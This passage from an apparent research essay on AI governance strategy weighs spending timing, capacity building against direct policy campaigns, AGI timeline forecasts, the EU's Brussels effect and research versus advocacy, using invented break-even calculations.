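Cotton-Barratt thought that the truth lies somewhere between the models and that neither scenario is better by several orders of magnitude. He also concluded that work aimed at the late scenario helps mainly by attracting more work, so people should design it with that in mind. The estimates behind these results varied so much that the first model gives 0.12 with the lowest estimate for every ratio and 153 with the highest. He said that switching from one person's estimates to another's might reverse the conclusion.

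In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) model a single funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI with human-level ability across most tasks. Each year the funder can save money or spend it on research or influence, to maximise the probability that AGI goes well. As preparation increases, this probability follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again.

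The table gives the average share of its capital that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030, according to Cook and Corlouer.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | about 25% | about 18% | about 15% |
| Medium | about 30% | about 12% | about 10% |
| Hard | about 35% | about 8% | about 5–6.5% |

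By one estimate, funders were spending at most about 3%. A difficult problem calls for faster spending when time is short and slower spending when there is plenty of time, because a funder with more time can save enough money to reach the steep part of the curve.

These results concern spending now versus saving, not policy versus capacity. "Research" in the model includes technical knowledge and skilled researchers, and "influence" includes personal connections and policies that have passed. But one of the assumptions is relevant to capacity. Cook guessed that influence over AI developers loses half its value in about 2.8 years, because the developers one has access to may fall behind and new ones may appear. His guess for research is about 23 years. If he is right, a network of contacts at today's leading companies is a poor thing to build for use in the late 2030s, while a body of knowledge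 would keep much more of its value.

Cook admitted to thinking about each parameter for at least five minutes, and sometimes no longer. The model also treats the arrival date of AGI as independent of the spending, so it omits any benefit from slowing AI development, one of the main things that a direct policy campaign might achieve. It assumes that the funder's money grows smoothly, but more than half of the wealth that Cook counted for the effective altruism movement belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt less than three weeks after the paper came out.

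*A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* (Sempere and Trammell, 2021) models a social movement that divides its people and money between direct work and recruitment. Some members leave or die each year, and recruitment has diminishing returns. Under these assumptions, the number of members levels off, as do the shares doing direct work and recruitment. The movement's spending keeps growing, and nearly all of it eventually goes either to recruitment or to direct work, depending on where money is the better substitute for people.

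The result holds only for a "patient" movement, meaning one with δ < *r* − γη. Here δ is the yearly discount rate, including the risk that the movement loses its resources or that a catastrophe makes them useless. The return on capital is *r*, the growth rate of labour productivity is γ, and η measures how quickly extra direct work loses value. An early draft of the model, *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements* (Sempere, 2020), used example values of 6% for *r*, 3% for γ and 1.1 for η, so δ has to be below 6% − 3.3% = 2.7% a year.

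AI governance probably fails that test. If transformative AI has a constant yearly chance of arriving and a 50% chance of arriving within 12 years, the yearly chance is about 5.6%. If a movement's resources become useless once transformative AI arrives, δ is at least that high, and the movement should not plan as though it had an indefinite future. Sempere and Trammell also listed the movement's ability to reduce near-term existential risk among the things they left out.

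The draft describes a trap that applies to any capacity-building programme. Sempere noted that investing for one more year can always look better than stopping now, even though investing forever and never acting is the worst plan. A field that keeps recruiting recruiters because it will be larger next year never does the work it was recruiting for. In *How valuable is movement growth?*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) called it obvious that movement building can't always be better than direct work. A deadline set by AI development rules out waiting forever, but nobody knows when that deadline is.

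### A worked break-even

None of these models compares a policy campaign with a training programme. The calculation below does, but it uses invented numbers and is meant only to show which assumptions matter most.

Suppose an advocate could spend a year campaigning for an AI law. The campaign has a 2% chance of causing a law to pass that would otherwise have failed. The law has a 50% chance of surviving until the decisive period. If it survives, it has a 60% chance of helping and a 20% chance of doing equal harm. The expected value, measured in helpful policies, is:

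0.02 × 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.004

The advocate could instead spend the year training people, who will be ready in four years and will then do three extra years of policy work between them. Each of those years has only a 1% chance of causing a policy to pass, because by then more people are competing for officials' attention. But the trainees can see the problem more clearly, so the chance that their policy helps, minus the chance that it harms, is 0.7 instead of 0.4. Their policy takes effect just before it matters, so the calculation ignores the risk of repeal. If *P* is the probability that the decisive period comes after the training has paid off, the value is:

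*P* × 3 × 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.021*P*

Training is better than direct policy work if *P* is above 0.004 / 0.021, or about 19%. If the programme produces only half a year of later work, its value is 0.0035*P*, which is below 0.004 even when *P* is 100%, so direct policy work is better however late advanced AI arrives.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Training is better if *P* exceeds |
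|---|---|
| No change | 19% |
| Training produces one year of later work instead of three | 57% |
| Training produces half a year of later work | Never |
| The campaign has a 5% chance of causing the law to pass | 48% |
| The law is twice as likely to do harm (40%) | 10% |
| Trainees judge policies no better than today's advocates | 33% |
| The campaign also produces two years of later work, through what people learn and whom it attracts | 57% |

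The campaign is better at any value of *P* if its chance of causing the law to pass is above 10.5%. That might happen in a rare political opening, such as when a minister has already decided to regulate and wants a draft within the week. The last row of the table quantifies the replies to Ord. If the campaign produced three years of later work as a byproduct, as much as the training programme does, training would lose its advantage.

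If Cook's guess about influence is right and the trainees' main asset is their contacts, half of the benefit is gone about three years after they are ready. If the decisive period comes then, the threshold doubles to 38%.

With the campaign unchanged, training is better whenever *P* multiplied by the years of later work per year of training is above 0.57. *P* can't exceed 1, and reasonable people might put it anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. The later work from each hour of training could be anywhere from half an hour to the hundred hours that Ord thought possible in 2014. This return is much less certain than timelines, which people argue about a great deal, and only records of what trainees went on to do can narrow the range.

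### Why a mixture is usually better

The example values one extra year of work. A funder assigning many years of work can't assume that each year spent on the better option is worth as much as the first, because the strongest applicants fill the first training places and the most promising bills get the first campaigns. For their model, Cook guessed that doubling yearly spending on influence would increase the growth in influence by only about 15%.

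If *P* is 50%, the first year of training effort is worth 0.0105 and the first year of campaigning is worth 0.004. Suppose the second year of each is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, as Cotton-Barratt assumed for research. A funder with ten years of work to assign does best with seven on training and three on campaigns, for a total of 0.0346. Putting all ten into training gives 0.0308, about a tenth less, even though the first year of training is worth more than twice as much as the first year of campaigning.

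The mixture also makes the disagreement about timelines less important. If *P* rises from 50% to 80%, the best division of ten people moves from seven and three to eight and two, so two funders who disagree that much about when AI will arrive should disagree about where to assign just one of the ten.

A movement can combine direct work and capacity building without each member doing both. One reader who replied to Ord thought that an excellent AI researcher should do AI research and an excellent evangelist should build the movement. Similarly, a skilled legislative drafter who ran a fellowship programme for the sake of balance would probably waste several years.

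### What current timelines imply

Ord returned to the subject twelve years later in *Broad Timelines* (2026), where he defined transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

Ord argued that most people should have a similarly wide distribution. Well-informed experts disagree, so anyone with a narrow forecast has to assume that nearly all the others are wrong. Many of those experts are also very uncertain. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario and a prominent believer in short timelines, thought that AI as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was most likely to arrive in 2028. But he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then, with a median of 2030 and an 80% interval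 stretching past 2050. Ord divided this forecast by US presidential term, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for later ones. Someone who planned only for the next term because it is the likeliest would ignore almost two-thirds of the probability.

#### The case for slow work

Ord thought people working on transformative AI probably undervalue projects that need five or more years to pay off. His examples include founding a research field, building a movement, finishing a PhD, rising through a government department, and training students in AI governance. He estimated that a book takes about five years to have a real impact and that transformative AI has about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time, so the risk of being too late reduces the book's expected value by only about a fifth. A project that seemed several times better than the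 alternatives would still be better after that reduction.

The reduction is larger for slower projects. On Ord's median timeline, a ten-year project might have little better than an even chance of paying off in time. He guessed that when someone's best option takes five to ten years, it is still the best about half the time after they consider timelines.

He supported the argument with examples of projects that had worked. Giving What We Can, which he launched with Will MacAskill in 2009 to encourage donations, has gained more than 10,000 members. AI governance was barely a field when Dafoe first described it to him, and now has hundreds of practitioners. These cases show that slow projects can have very large effects, but they are weak evidence of how much such projects usually achieve, since movements and fields that failed to grow are much harder to remember.

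Longer timelines also make today's political details less useful. Ord noted that by 2035 the United States will have had at least two more presidential elections, different companies may lead the industry, and China may have caught up in chips. A campaign built around one administration's priorities could lose most of its value by then, while a person's understanding of how governments regulate new technology would lose much less.

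#### The case for acting at once

Ord also wanted governments, academics and civil society to hedge more against AI arriving early. That means giving short timelines somewhat more weight than their probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared if AI comes soon. He thought people already working on the problem were hedging strongly, and might even be betting on an early arrival, though he couldn't be sure because it is hard to know what everyone is working on.

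In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord agreed that work for short timelines is more concrete and more neglected. His median date for transformative AI was 2038, but he could not rule it out within nine months. He rejected the advice that everyone should do only work that produces results in a year or two, and preferred that different people specialise in different timelines. His example was a European alternative to the American AI companies. It would be pointless if transformative AI arrives in two years, but might be the most important project of all if it arrives in ten.

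A stronger argument for immediate direct work than Ord's hedge is that work for an early arrival often remains useful if AI comes late. A good reporting law passed in 2027, for example, may still be in force in 2037. Slower work can't help if AI arrives before it produces results, so a training programme that produces its first experienced advisers in 2031 can do nothing about a decision in 2029.

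The worked example can also account for early preparation being more valuable. Suppose a helpful policy is worth three times as much if the decisive period comes within four years, because so few other protections would exist by then. The value of campaigning becomes 0.004 × (3 − 2*P*), and training is better only if *P* is above 41%, compared with 19% before. This is another form of Cotton-Barratt's argument that each piece of work on the early scenario would count for more, because he expected that scenario to receive much less work in total.

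#### The newest forecasts

Forecasts in 2026 differ by two decades, partly because they concern different events. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, tracks a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In its next update, the group said its timelines had shortened slightly again.

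Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines many users' predictions, have instead moved later. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, Metaculus users in February 2026 gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, and both dates were two years later than a year before.

The longest forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a median date of 2047 if it arrives by then. The experts' median was 2050. The institute uses a demanding definition of AGI, which requires AI to outperform the great majority of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

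| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | A company would rather lose its software engineers than its coding AI | Median mid-2028 |
| Metaculus users, reported by 80,000 Hours | AGI, by a four-part definition | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and doubles the rate of progress | Median 2038 |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | AGI, by a demanding definition, if it arrives before 2100 | Median 2047 |
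| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | The same | Median 2050 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that AI's benchmark results had outpaced the near-term expectations of most forecasters on its panel. This is only a weak reason to doubt the 2047 and 2050 medians, because a system can improve quickly on coding tests and still take many years to outperform professionals in every occupation. The panel expects rapid progress on narrower tasks. Its median superforecaster thought that by 2028 AI would succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, and its median expert expected this by 2030.

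The important date for policy may come well before any of these events, because Muehlhauser's crunch time could begin while AI is still fairly limited. *P* should therefore be lower than the chance that transformative AI is more than four years away.

On Ord's numbers, that chance is at least 80%. If the decisive period begins only when transformative AI arrives, a four-year training programme needs to produce about 0.7 years of later work for each year of effort to match the campaign in the original example. Someone who accepts Kokotajlo's median and thinks the decisive period begins with the Automated Coder would put *P* below 50%. At 40%, the programme needs to produce about 1.4 years. If early preparation is worth three times as much, the requirements rise to 1.0 years at 80% and 3.1 years at 40%. A programme that produces three years of later work per year of effort would be clearly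 worthwhile on Ord's numbers and would roughly break even at 40%.

The disagreement matters much less for capacity that is ready quickly. A six-month government placement for an experienced technology lawyer would finish in 2027, before every median in the table. A four- or five-year PhD that begins in late 2026 would finish in 2030 or 2031, and on the Metaculus forecast the chance that AGI arrives first is between 25% and 50%.

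## How do funders and workers use these stories to set priorities?

A funder must choose among projects that may all have plausible stories for impact. In 2021, Muehlhauser explained why Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) found this difficult and what he thought individuals should do in the meantime. The foundation had been making AI governance grants since about 2015 but had struggled to find enough good ones to spend as fast as it wanted.

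### Why Muehlhauser recommended building skill and credibility

One problem was a shortage of longtermists. Muehlhauser guessed that a few thousand people in the world would call themselves primarily longtermist, compared with about 700,000 registered Libertarian voters in the United States, and few of these longtermists had the skills for AI governance. Most of his grants therefore went to people who, as far as he knew, were not longtermists.

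This would have mattered less if Muehlhauser had known what to ask them to do. If a funder is confident that better security at AI companies reduces existential risk, it can pay any competent security expert to work on it. But Muehlhauser lacked that confidence about most intermediate goals. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing them with experienced people in the field, who agreed on very little, not even on whether faster AI progress raises or lowers existential risk.

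Research might have settled some of these questions, but Muehlhauser found it hard to define projects that would do so for researchers who weren't thinking about the long-term future themselves. The shortage of longtermists made it harder to learn which goals were good, and not knowing this made it harder to make use of people who weren't longtermists.

Because of these problems, he advised longtermists to choose projects and jobs partly for what they would learn and which skills they would develop. He thought one good option was to spend years earning credibility in a government or company while studying how to help in different scenarios. If the right goals became clearer, they would be in a position to pursue them. They would also understand the constraints on officials and executives, which would help them work out what those goals should be.

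Muehlhauser suggested preparing for crunch time in particular. If it comes before 2100, he thought it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years. He expected many of the main decisions to be made by technology and national security officials in the United States, China and a few other places, by technology companies with very large computing resources, and perhaps by a few semiconductor firms. He gave no argument for these guesses and warned that many of the most important decisions might come before crunch time.

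This advice uses the indirect pathway to postpone a choice between goals, which can make sense in a case like this invented one. Suppose a campaign would slow AI progress, which is worth 100 units if slower progress is good and −100 if it is bad. A funder who thinks it is 55% likely to be good expects the campaign to be worth 0.55 × 100 − 0.45 × 100 = 10 units. A training programme would have a quarter of the effect, but its graduates could decide later whether to speed AI up or slow it down. If they choose correctly 80% of the time, the programme is worth 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 25 = 15 units.

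The campaign becomes the better choice once the funder is more than 57.5% confident that slower progress is good. So in this example, postponing the choice is best only if the funder is almost completely unsure which direction is right and expects the graduates to have a much better idea.

One commenter, who had helped governments make long-term decisions, thought that useful intermediate goals were fairly easy to find. Their example was ensuring that people with influence over AI are well equipped to make good decisions at critical moments. From this they derived specific policies, such as clarifying who is responsible when a military buys AI software. They had seen little sign of the exercises that planners in other fields use, such as listing possible goals or rehearsing different futures. People at several research organisations had told them that nobody was doing this work.

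Muehlhauser replied that people had done a fair amount of it privately, but it had usually failed to convince anyone who didn't already sympathise with its conclusions. There wasn't even consensus on making governments generally smarter about AI policy. Some people objected more because they thought this wouldn't be important enough than because they thought it would do harm.

The two partly applied different standards. The commenter looked for goals that seemed beneficial, while Muehlhauser needed grants with a high enough expected benefit per dollar, and otherwise preferred to save the money or spend it elsewhere. The commenter's example is also a capacity goal, so everyone in the field could accept it and still disagree about which laws those well-equipped officials should pass.

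### Asking the field which goals are good

Open Philanthropy commissioned Rethink Priorities to put the question to more people. In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities sent a survey on 53 intermediate goals to 229 people, and 107 replied. They rated the goals, suggested others, and gave their theory of victory, their estimate of existential risk from AI, and their forecast for transformative AI.

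These extra questions matter because people can disagree about a goal for different reasons. If one respondent opposes a slow programme of international talks because she expects transformative AI in five years, better evidence about timelines might change her mind. That evidence would not persuade a respondent who opposes the talks because he thinks governments would break any agreement.

The public announcement of the survey doesn't include the ratings, but readers can request a summary if they agree to rules about sharing it. More than half of the people invited didn't reply, so a goal that was popular among the 107 respondents could still be controversial in the field.

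The survey also aged quickly. In a comment on the announcement, a manager at Rethink Priorities said that the survey came before ChatGPT and other events that created new policy opportunities, so the report might seem to have odd omissions. The manager was pleased that two training programmes had put the report on their reading lists. This is a good example of an indirect benefit, since the project was intended to help funders choose between goals but also became teaching material for newcomers.

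John Wentworth objected to the whole method. In *What I Would Do If I Were Working On AI Governance* (2023), he wrote as an outsider who thought that most people in the field were not addressing any important bottleneck. When a reader asked about research on intermediate goals, he replied that it could be valuable but should not take the form of a survey. He wanted people to reason backwards from the final aim, such as avoiding extinction, to what would have to happen first, then look for flaws in each idea and collect information about the available options. The main purpose would be to discover goals and obstacles that nobody had thought of.

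Wentworth accepted that a survey can create common knowledge, meaning people learn what others think and know that the others have learned it too. This is more useful to a funder than he suggested. If a third of respondents think a goal is harmful, the funder has a good reason to talk to them before paying for it, even if the rest are enthusiastic.

But he was right that agreement is weak evidence that a goal is good. Many people in a small field have read the same essays and talked to the same colleagues, so 50 favourable answers may contain little more information than five. Respondents could suggest new goals, but a survey can't test whether those goals would succeed.

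### How assumptions reorder the same projects

Maas approached the disagreement another way, by describing the sets of beliefs behind it. He defined a strategic perspective as a cluster of related views about AI governance, including assumptions about the technology and politics, a rough idea of what success would look like, historical analogies, and intermediate goals with near-term actions that would contribute to them.

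The table applies this idea to four invented projects: security rules for leading AI companies, EU safety rules for AI products, research on how to verify an AI treaty, and a programme that starts junior staff on government careers.

| Assumption | Most promising project | Least promising project |
|---|---|---|
| One American company builds transformative AI within three years. | Security rules, because a theft could give rivals the same technology. | Junior staff, who would still have little authority. |
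| Many companies sell gradually better AI products over the next fifteen years. | EU product rules, because the companies want European customers. | Treaty research, because no single dangerous project needs international control. |
| The United States and China run secret military AI projects for the next ten years. | Treaty research, because neither side would trust the other's promises. | EU product rules, which would not reach either project. |
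| The main decisions are fifteen years away, and nobody knows what they will concern. | Junior staff, who would be senior by then. | Security rules for today's leading companies, which may no longer lead. |

Each project ranks first under one set of assumptions and last under another, so two funders could agree on how well every project would achieve its immediate aim and still rank the projects in opposite orders.

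Maas distinguished three things the field might want. Strategic clarity means having a detailed model of the problem that leads to a clear plan. Strategic consensus means that nearly everyone shares the same plan. Strategic coherence requires only that different groups' plans don't catastrophically interfere with each other. He thought the field might do well with several clear perspectives and no consensus, provided it had coherence.

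This suggests funding projects that suit different perspectives, as long as they don't undo each other. Treaty research and government careers are compatible, but a campaign to speed up American AI and one to slow it down can't both succeed, and a funder who pays for both may achieve nothing. The same conflict can arise when one person's views change. In 2022, Muehlhauser weakly favoured American subsidies for AI research and semiconductor manufacturing. A year later he weakly expected them to do harm, partly because they might bring transformative AI sooner.

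### Should someone in 2022 have worked on EU AI policy?

A graduate choosing a career in 2022 could have gone to work in Brussels, where the EU was negotiating the law that became its AI Act. Few longtermists expected a European company to lead AI development, so the story that this work would have a direct impact depended mainly on European rules affecting companies and governments elsewhere.

The best-known way this happens is the Brussels effect, the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the EU's power to influence regulation worldwide through the size of its market. For example, Microsoft chose to apply the EU's data protection law to its services everywhere, although the law required this only for people in the EU.

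*Reasons why EU laws/policies might be important for AI outcomes*, a forum post, lists three other ways EU laws could affect AI outcomes. Busy or inexpert officials elsewhere might copy them. They might make regulation seem normal. Other countries might also learn from Europe's mistakes, with less at stake than if they experimented on the leading AI companies themselves. The post also considers a future in which perhaps three to ten developers matter. At least one could well be European, and EU law would then apply to it directly.

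#### When the Brussels effect works

A second post, *EU's importance for AI governance is conditional on AI trajectories*, checks whether five conditions for the Brussels effect from Bradford's book hold in two scenarios. In the slow scenario, private companies release gradually better AI products. In the fast one, governments and a few companies race for a sudden breakthrough, and the winner takes nearly everything.

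| Condition | Slow scenario | Fast scenario |
|---|---|---|
| The EU wants to regulate AI. | Yes | Yes |
| The EU market is too valuable to give up. | Yes | No. Winning the race is worth more than European sales. |
| EU institutions are able to regulate AI. | Yes, because product rules are one of their main strengths. | No. Member states block rules that conflict with their national interests, and the EU has little power over a race between other countries. |
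| Companies and governments can't easily escape the rules. | Yes | No. Developers move away, or lose to rivals that do. |
| Making a separate version for Europe isn't worthwhile. | Yes | Yes |

The post's author agreed in the comments that a fuller analysis would separate several questions that the two scenarios combine. AI could improve very quickly while companies still compete for ordinary customers, and the EU market would then keep much of its influence. A reader also suggested that companies worried about losing control of their AI might welcome regulation.

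The five conditions are about whether a rule spreads, and a bad rule can spread too. Someone who had spent much of their career contributing to the EU's AI rules thought ineffective regulation was by far the most likely way for the project to fail. They imagined an equivalent of the cookie banner, with developers ticking a box to confirm that their algorithm shares humanity's values. The Brussels effect could spread that box to companies around the world without making anyone safer.

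#### What the graduate would gain anyway

*Reasons why EU laws/policies might be important for AI outcomes* mentions career capital separately from the effects of the policies. In this indirect story, someone who works on EU rules gains knowledge, skills, connections and credibility that may be useful in AI policy elsewhere.

Some of these gains transfer better than others. An official who moves from Brussels to Washington would still know how companies look for loopholes in a technical standard, but would have to rebuild most of their contacts. Nationality also matters, since many government jobs are open only to citizens. Muehlhauser listed the Netherlands among the places where important decisions might happen, because of its role in making semiconductors. A Dutch graduate who started in Brussels and later joined the Dutch government might influence the supply of chip-making equipment,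 even if no company outside Europe followed an EU rule.

With some invented numbers, the graduate can compare the two stories. Suppose the direct benefit of EU work is 10 units in the slow scenario and 1 in the fast one, and the career capital is worth 4 in either. If *p* is the probability of the slow scenario, the total is:

10*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) + 4 = 5 + 9*p*

An American graduate whose best alternative is a job in Congress, worth 11 units, should choose the EU only if *p* is above 67%. For a European whose best alternative is worth 8 units, the threshold is 33%. Someone who put *p* at 50% in 2022 could reasonably have advised the European to go to Brussels and the American to stay in the US.

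The comparison is about one person's options, and the best choice for the field could be different. *Reasons why EU laws/policies might be important for AI outcomes* lists all these possible benefits, but its author still thought that AI governance people were probably paying enough attention to the EU already.

#### What happened to the Brussels effect

Charles Mok, a Stanford researcher and former Hong Kong legislator, argued in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) that the Brussels effect is weaker for AI than it was for online shopping and social media. The effect is passive, because it relies on foreign companies wanting to sell in Europe. Meanwhile, the United States and China are competing over AI with subsidies and export controls, and the EU finds it much harder to agree on an industrial policy than on a digital law.

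Many other countries want AI models trained on their own languages and cultures, and national companies to build them. Some European politicians and businesses, especially in France and Germany, also think the AI Act is too burdensome. In the United States, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office and presented regulation as an obstacle to beating China.

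Mok thought the size of the EU market still mattered as much for AI as it had for earlier technologies, and he wanted the EU to promote its approach more actively. His essay is an argument about politics and doesn't count the companies or governments that have followed European AI rules, so it can't show how much weaker the effect has become.

If he is right, the two-scenario analysis missed that national rivalry could weaken the Brussels effect without the sudden breakthrough of the fast scenario. The effect weakened while companies were still releasing a series of better products, which was supposed to be the favourable case.

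In the graduate's calculation, halving the direct benefit in the slow scenario from 10 to 5 changes the total to 5 + 4*p*. The American should then never choose the EU, and the European should choose it only if *p* is above 75%. This gives a European who chose the EU in 2022 a reason to ask in 2026 whether to stay, though it doesn't mean the original choice was a mistake, because the evidence wasn't available then. The answer will depend partly on how much of their career capital would be useful elsewhere.

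### From uncertain goals to specific policies

Muehlhauser became more willing to recommend policies after 2021. In April 2023 he published *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, in which he recalled how difficult it had been two years earlier to know which goals to pursue. He said much had changed since then and listed policies he thought would improve the odds of good outcomes from AI.

Several ideas concerned the most capable AI models. Developers would need a licence to build them, tight security to prevent theft, and safety tests, including some by an independent auditor. The models would also face export controls. Other ideas concerned computing power. The government would track advanced chips, license large clusters of them, require security features on the chips, and make sure that clusters could be shut down quickly. Muehlhauser also wanted companies to report certain incidents.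 He favoured clearer legal liability for harm, an antitrust exemption for companies that cooperate on safety, and public money for research on both AI safety and defensive information security.

He warned that none of the ideas had received enough scrutiny or was ready to implement, and that any of them might do more harm than good. He said the list shouldn't convince anyone, since it explained little of his reasoning. He was an unpaid board member of Anthropic, an AI company that many of these rules would cover, though he held no shares in it.

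The list is partly consistent with Muehlhauser's earlier advice, since many of the policies would give the government capacity that it could use in different ways later. Officials who track chips, for instance, can learn who could train a powerful model without having to commit to stopping anyone. Muehlhauser thought it was more important to create the ability to slow AI progress during the most dangerous period than to slow it immediately. This partly avoids the old disagreement about whether slower progress is better, since people can support creating that ability before they agree on when to use it.

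The policies also depend on each other. Muehlhauser pointed out that developers could evade other rules by using undeclared chips, and that security requirements would be hard to enforce if nobody knew which companies were building the most capable models. Backing chip tracking therefore makes several of the other policies more likely to work, while a funder who backs only the security requirements may get much less than one-twelfth of the value of the whole list.

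The economist Tyler Cowen accepted some of the ideas if officials applied them liberally, but he strongly opposed the security features on chips, which he saw as a proposal for complete surveillance of computers. He expected them to drive activity underground and damage the reputation of effective altruism. If Cowen was right about the reputation, the direct story would be a reason to pursue this policy and the indirect story a reason not to, because advocates would lose credibility in getting it adopted.

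### Research against advocacy

Once a funder knows which policies it wants, it has to decide how much more to spend on studying them and how much on persuading governments to adopt them. In 2023, Wentworth thought the main bottleneck for ambitious laws was drafting, which meant working out which officials should do what, finding wording that would make them do it, and predicting how companies would respond. He expected that if the public was worried enough about AI, congressional offices would look for proposals themselves, and anyone with a finished draft would be in high demand.

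Jason Green-Lowe put more weight on persuasion. He was the executive director of the Center for AI Policy, which tried to convince Congress to pass strong AI safety laws. In his 2025 series of posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, he estimated that the United States had 202.5 full-time equivalent AI governance researchers and 55.75 advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate.

He counted them from job titles on public websites and LinkedIn, leaving out technical safety researchers, field-builders and government employees. He shared the list only privately, so readers can't easily check how he classified people. He considered that many researchers also talk to officials. He calculated that the ratio would still be almost three to one if all of them spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and were half as effective at it as professionals.

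#### Is the ratio wrong?

Green-Lowe ranked work by its distance from the people who can change AI companies' incentives. Legislators and regulators are closest. Advocates try to persuade them, drafters write the bills that advocates promote, commentators improve those bills, and theorists produce ideas that commentators might use. He thought most AI governance research was three or four steps away. He also thought a field usually needs more people doing its central task than supporting it.

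A simple model shows what this argument assumes. Suppose the total effect of a field is *A*<sup>b</sup> × *R*<sup>a</sup>, where *A* is the number of advocates and *R* the number of researchers. If every worker costs the same, the best ratio of researchers to advocates is *a*/*b*. Green-Lowe thought that gains grow roughly in proportion to the number of extra core workers until the field is saturated, so *b* is 1. Then 3.6 researchers per advocate would be the right ratio only if doubling the number of researchers made each advocate about twelve times as effective, which is hard to believe.

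But the answer changes if Congress's attention is limited. If doubling the number of advocates increases their total effect by only 15%, *b* is about 0.2. A ratio of 3.6 is then right if doubling the number of researchers increases their total effect by about 65%. That still seems high, but it isn't absurd. The dispute is therefore partly about how quickly extra advocates become less useful, which a count of job titles doesn't measure.

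Green-Lowe's experience in Washington suggests that there was still plenty for new advocates to do. In December 2024 he met with at least five congressional offices that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. Talking with him helped those offices in a way that more theoretical research would not have.

He didn't deny that research can build credibility and connections, or help the field choose better policies, but he thought these benefits were smaller than the benefit of another person talking to politicians. Dafoe would have put much more weight on them, since he believed most of the value of governance research lies outside its findings. But Dafoe's estimate doesn't show whether research or advocacy is more valuable, because advocates also gain expertise and connections, and their connections are more likely to include people who write laws.

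#### Is it too early to ask for laws?

In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025), Green-Lowe replied to Muehlhauser. He thought that being merely tentative about AI safety policies was no longer appropriate. He wanted AI companies to have to check with someone else, such as an insurer, an auditor, a regulator or a safety researcher with whistleblower protection, before releasing a billion-dollar model. He thought anyone who still opposed such rules should name a specific downside that might outweigh the benefits.

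This is a reasonable demand to make of someone who opposes all regulation, but a weaker reply to Muehlhauser, who found it hard in 2021 to know whether particular policies would help. Green-Lowe argued that superintelligence is dangerous enough to justify a wide range of regulations, any of which would be better than none. But a serious danger doesn't make every response to it useful. A badly designed audit, for example, could persuade the public that an unsafe model is safe, making the risk higher than if nobody had required the audit.

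One reader pointed out that advocates had worked with the Biden administration on technical measures that had been fairly neutral, and that the administration's support was enough to turn Republicans against them. Green-Lowe agreed that this was part of the problem with earlier advocacy. He thought advocates should insist on sponsors from both parties, and that the 2023 executive order on AI would have reduced catastrophic risk only slightly while making later laws harder to pass. The reader thought the order had been worthwhile because it drew attention to safety evaluations.

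If Green-Lowe is right about the order, its advocates achieved their immediate aim but reduced their capacity to achieve the next one. Clarke's indirect story for policy work, in which the field gains credibility and connections even when a policy is doubtful, leaves out the possibility that a successful campaign loses advocates the support of half of Congress. Even a failed campaign, by contrast, can leave them with allies in both parties.

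Another critic argued that Green-Lowe was underestimating how many ideas the field has to consider before any is worth drafting. Green-Lowe replied that he didn't mind people proposing five or ten times as many ideas as they turned into formal policies, but he objected to their spending five or ten times as much time on proposing as on drafting, because coming up with an idea should be quick by comparison.

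#### Why a funder might still prefer research

Research is usually a safer grant than advocacy. One writer who wanted much more advocacy acknowledged that failed research mostly wastes effort, while advocacy can make an issue partisan or lock in a bad law. The writer still thought that anyone who sees a real chance of transformative AI within five years should accept the risks of advocacy, and that many funders were acting as if such AI were decades away.

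Advocacy is also hard to judge from outside. A funder can read a paper or ask an expert to read it, but to judge an advocacy group, it needs to know whether the group is offending legislators, whether its proposals are realistic, and whether it is taking attention away from better groups. One reader of Green-Lowe's series said they lacked this information and didn't feel qualified to assess such a group without it. Green-Lowe complained that the funders concerned with existential risk appeared to have no formal criteria for making these decisions.

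Green-Lowe had a personal stake in the question. The first post in the series was partly an appeal for money, after the traditional donors had declined to keep funding the Center for AI Policy. He wrote that without new donations the center would have to shut down within 30 days, which would damage its relationships with Congress and make it harder for later advocates to be heard. Ending funding for direct policy work can therefore also reduce capacity, and those relationships may take years to rebuild.

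## Have the direct policy stories come true?

Clarke published his overview in January 2022, so the policies he used as examples have had nearly five years to succeed or fail. For each one, a funder can ask whether a government or company adopted it, whether it is still in force, and whether it would have been adopted without the people who argued for it. Nobody has measured whether any of these policies lowered existential risk, so the record covers only what governments and companies did.

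### How to tell whether advocates changed a policy

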